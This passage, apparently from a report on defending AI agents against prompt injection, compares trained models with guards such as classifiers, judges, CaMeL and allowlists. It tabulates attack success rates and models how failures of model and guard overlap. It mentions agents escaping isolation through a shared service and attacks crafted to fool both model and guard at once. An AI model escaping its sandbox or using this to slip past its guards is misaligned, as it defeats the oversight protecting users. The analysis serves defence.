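The position paper responds that OpenAI had not applied the principles completely, since the agents got out through a shared service that the isolation did not properly cover. This diagnosis is fair, but if experienced engineers failed to apply the principles fully, a small company has limited assurance that it can, and the paper concedes that such systems are difficult to build. The incident is also evidence against relying on guards alone, because a model more inclined to stay within its task might not have looked for a way out.

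The two sides partly agree. The position paper accepts that a robust model reduces the burden on other defences, and supports letting models plan while separate software authorises protected actions. They still disagree about harms that nobody can yet write a rule for. Software can enforce a daily cap, so there is little reason to trust the model with it. But no enforceable policy exists for an email that might embarrass the user, so preventing that harm depends mostly on the model's judgement.

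### Tests on the same tasks

Several tests compare a model with and without a guard on the same attacks. In one test of LlamaFirewall, reported by VentureBeat, an injection classifier and a second model that audits the agent's behaviour cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. Nobody seems to have published a clean experiment that trains one model in two ways and tests each version with and without the same guard.

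An earlier VentureBeat article gives success rates for repeated attacks. After 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, 78.6% of attacks had succeeded without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none succeeded in 200 attempts even without safeguards, so an agent's environment can matter more than its safeguards.

The next table compares these results with tests from Peters-Gill and colleagues, Trajectory Labs and Ray. The last column shows the share of successful attacks that remained, calculated as the attack success rate with the guard divided by the rate without it.

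| Test | Success without the guard | Success with the guard | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, average over five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Ray's strict judge | 4.74% | 0.42% | 9% |
| LlamaFirewall on AgentDojo | 17.6% | 1.75% | 10% |
| Auto-review with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% | 31% |
| Ray's lighter judge | 4.74% | 3.16% | 67% |
| Safeguards for Opus 4.6, 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% | 73% |

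CaMeL let the fewest attacks succeed, and it doesn't depend on recognising them. Ray's strict judge also did well, but only by blocking 78% of all calls. The Auto-review comparison also changed the agent's access, so the judge may not be responsible for the whole effect.

The choice of model can matter more than the guard. In the Trajectory Labs test, Anthropic's latest models resisted more attacks with no judge than Sol did with one. Anthropic commissioned that test, but in OpenAI's own office tests, Astra without a confirmation policy also did better than Sol with one. For prompt injection, a builder may gain more by switching to a more resistant model than by adding a judge to a weaker one. None of these tests measured sanctions checks or daily caps, where a better model would make little difference.

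### When the model and the guard fail together

Suppose an injection fools the model in 1% of attempts, and a guard misses 10% of harmful calls. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the share of attempts that do harm is

1% × 10% = 0.1%.

If a guard cuts an attack's success rate from 1% to 0.1%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 10% chance of at least one success, compared with 63% against the model alone. Anthropic has described a 1% success rate for attacks on its browser agent as a meaningful risk, so a tenfold reduction would be valuable.

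Independence is a strong assumption, though. The 10% miss rate is usually measured on a general collection of harmful calls, but the risk here depends on how often the guard misses the calls that a fooled model proposes. If whatever fools the model also fools the guard, the guard stops none of those calls and the risk stays at 1%, even if the guard's miss rate on its test collection is truly 10%.

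Real cases probably lie in between. Let *a* be the chance that an attempt fools the model and *m* the guard's ordinary miss rate, and suppose that a share *s* of the attempts that fool the model are certain to fool the guard as well. The risk per attempt is then

*a* × [*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*].

With the same rates as before, an overlap of one attack in nine doubles the risk from 0.1% to 0.2%, and an overlap of one in two raises it to 0.55%. Once the overlap is large, lowering the guard's ordinary miss rate helps little. At *s* = 50%, cutting *m* from 10% to 1% lowers the risk only from 0.55% to about 0.5%.

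OpenAI's office tests illustrate such overlap, although the second safeguard there was an instruction and not a guard. The confirmation policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and the change of model cut them from 38.0% to 6.8%. If the two had worked independently, using both would have left

38.0% × (7.4/38.0) × (6.8/38.0) ≈ 1.3%.

The measured rate was 4.3%, more than three times as high. Guards and training seem to prevent many of the same errors, and the remaining cases are hard for both.

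A guard is more likely to miss the same attacks as the agent when it is also a language model and reads the same text, because a convincing forgery may fool both. An attacker can also target both deliberately. The position paper cites research in which separately developed attacks on the model and the guard got past both when combined.

Builders can reduce the overlap by giving the guard different information. Anthropic, for example, withholds tool results from its judge for coding agents. Some overlap remains because the judge still relies on its own interpretation of what the user wanted.

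A deterministic rule doesn't interpret text, so the attacker's wording can't affect it. An allowlist blocks every transfer to an unlisted account, however persuasive the email, but misses every harmful transfer to a listed one. A single miss rate, such as 10%, is therefore misleading for a rule. The combined risk is zero if the attacker can use only his own unlisted account and every payment passes through the guard. If he can profit from a payment to a listed supplier, the rule adds no protection, and the risk is the same as with the trained model alone.
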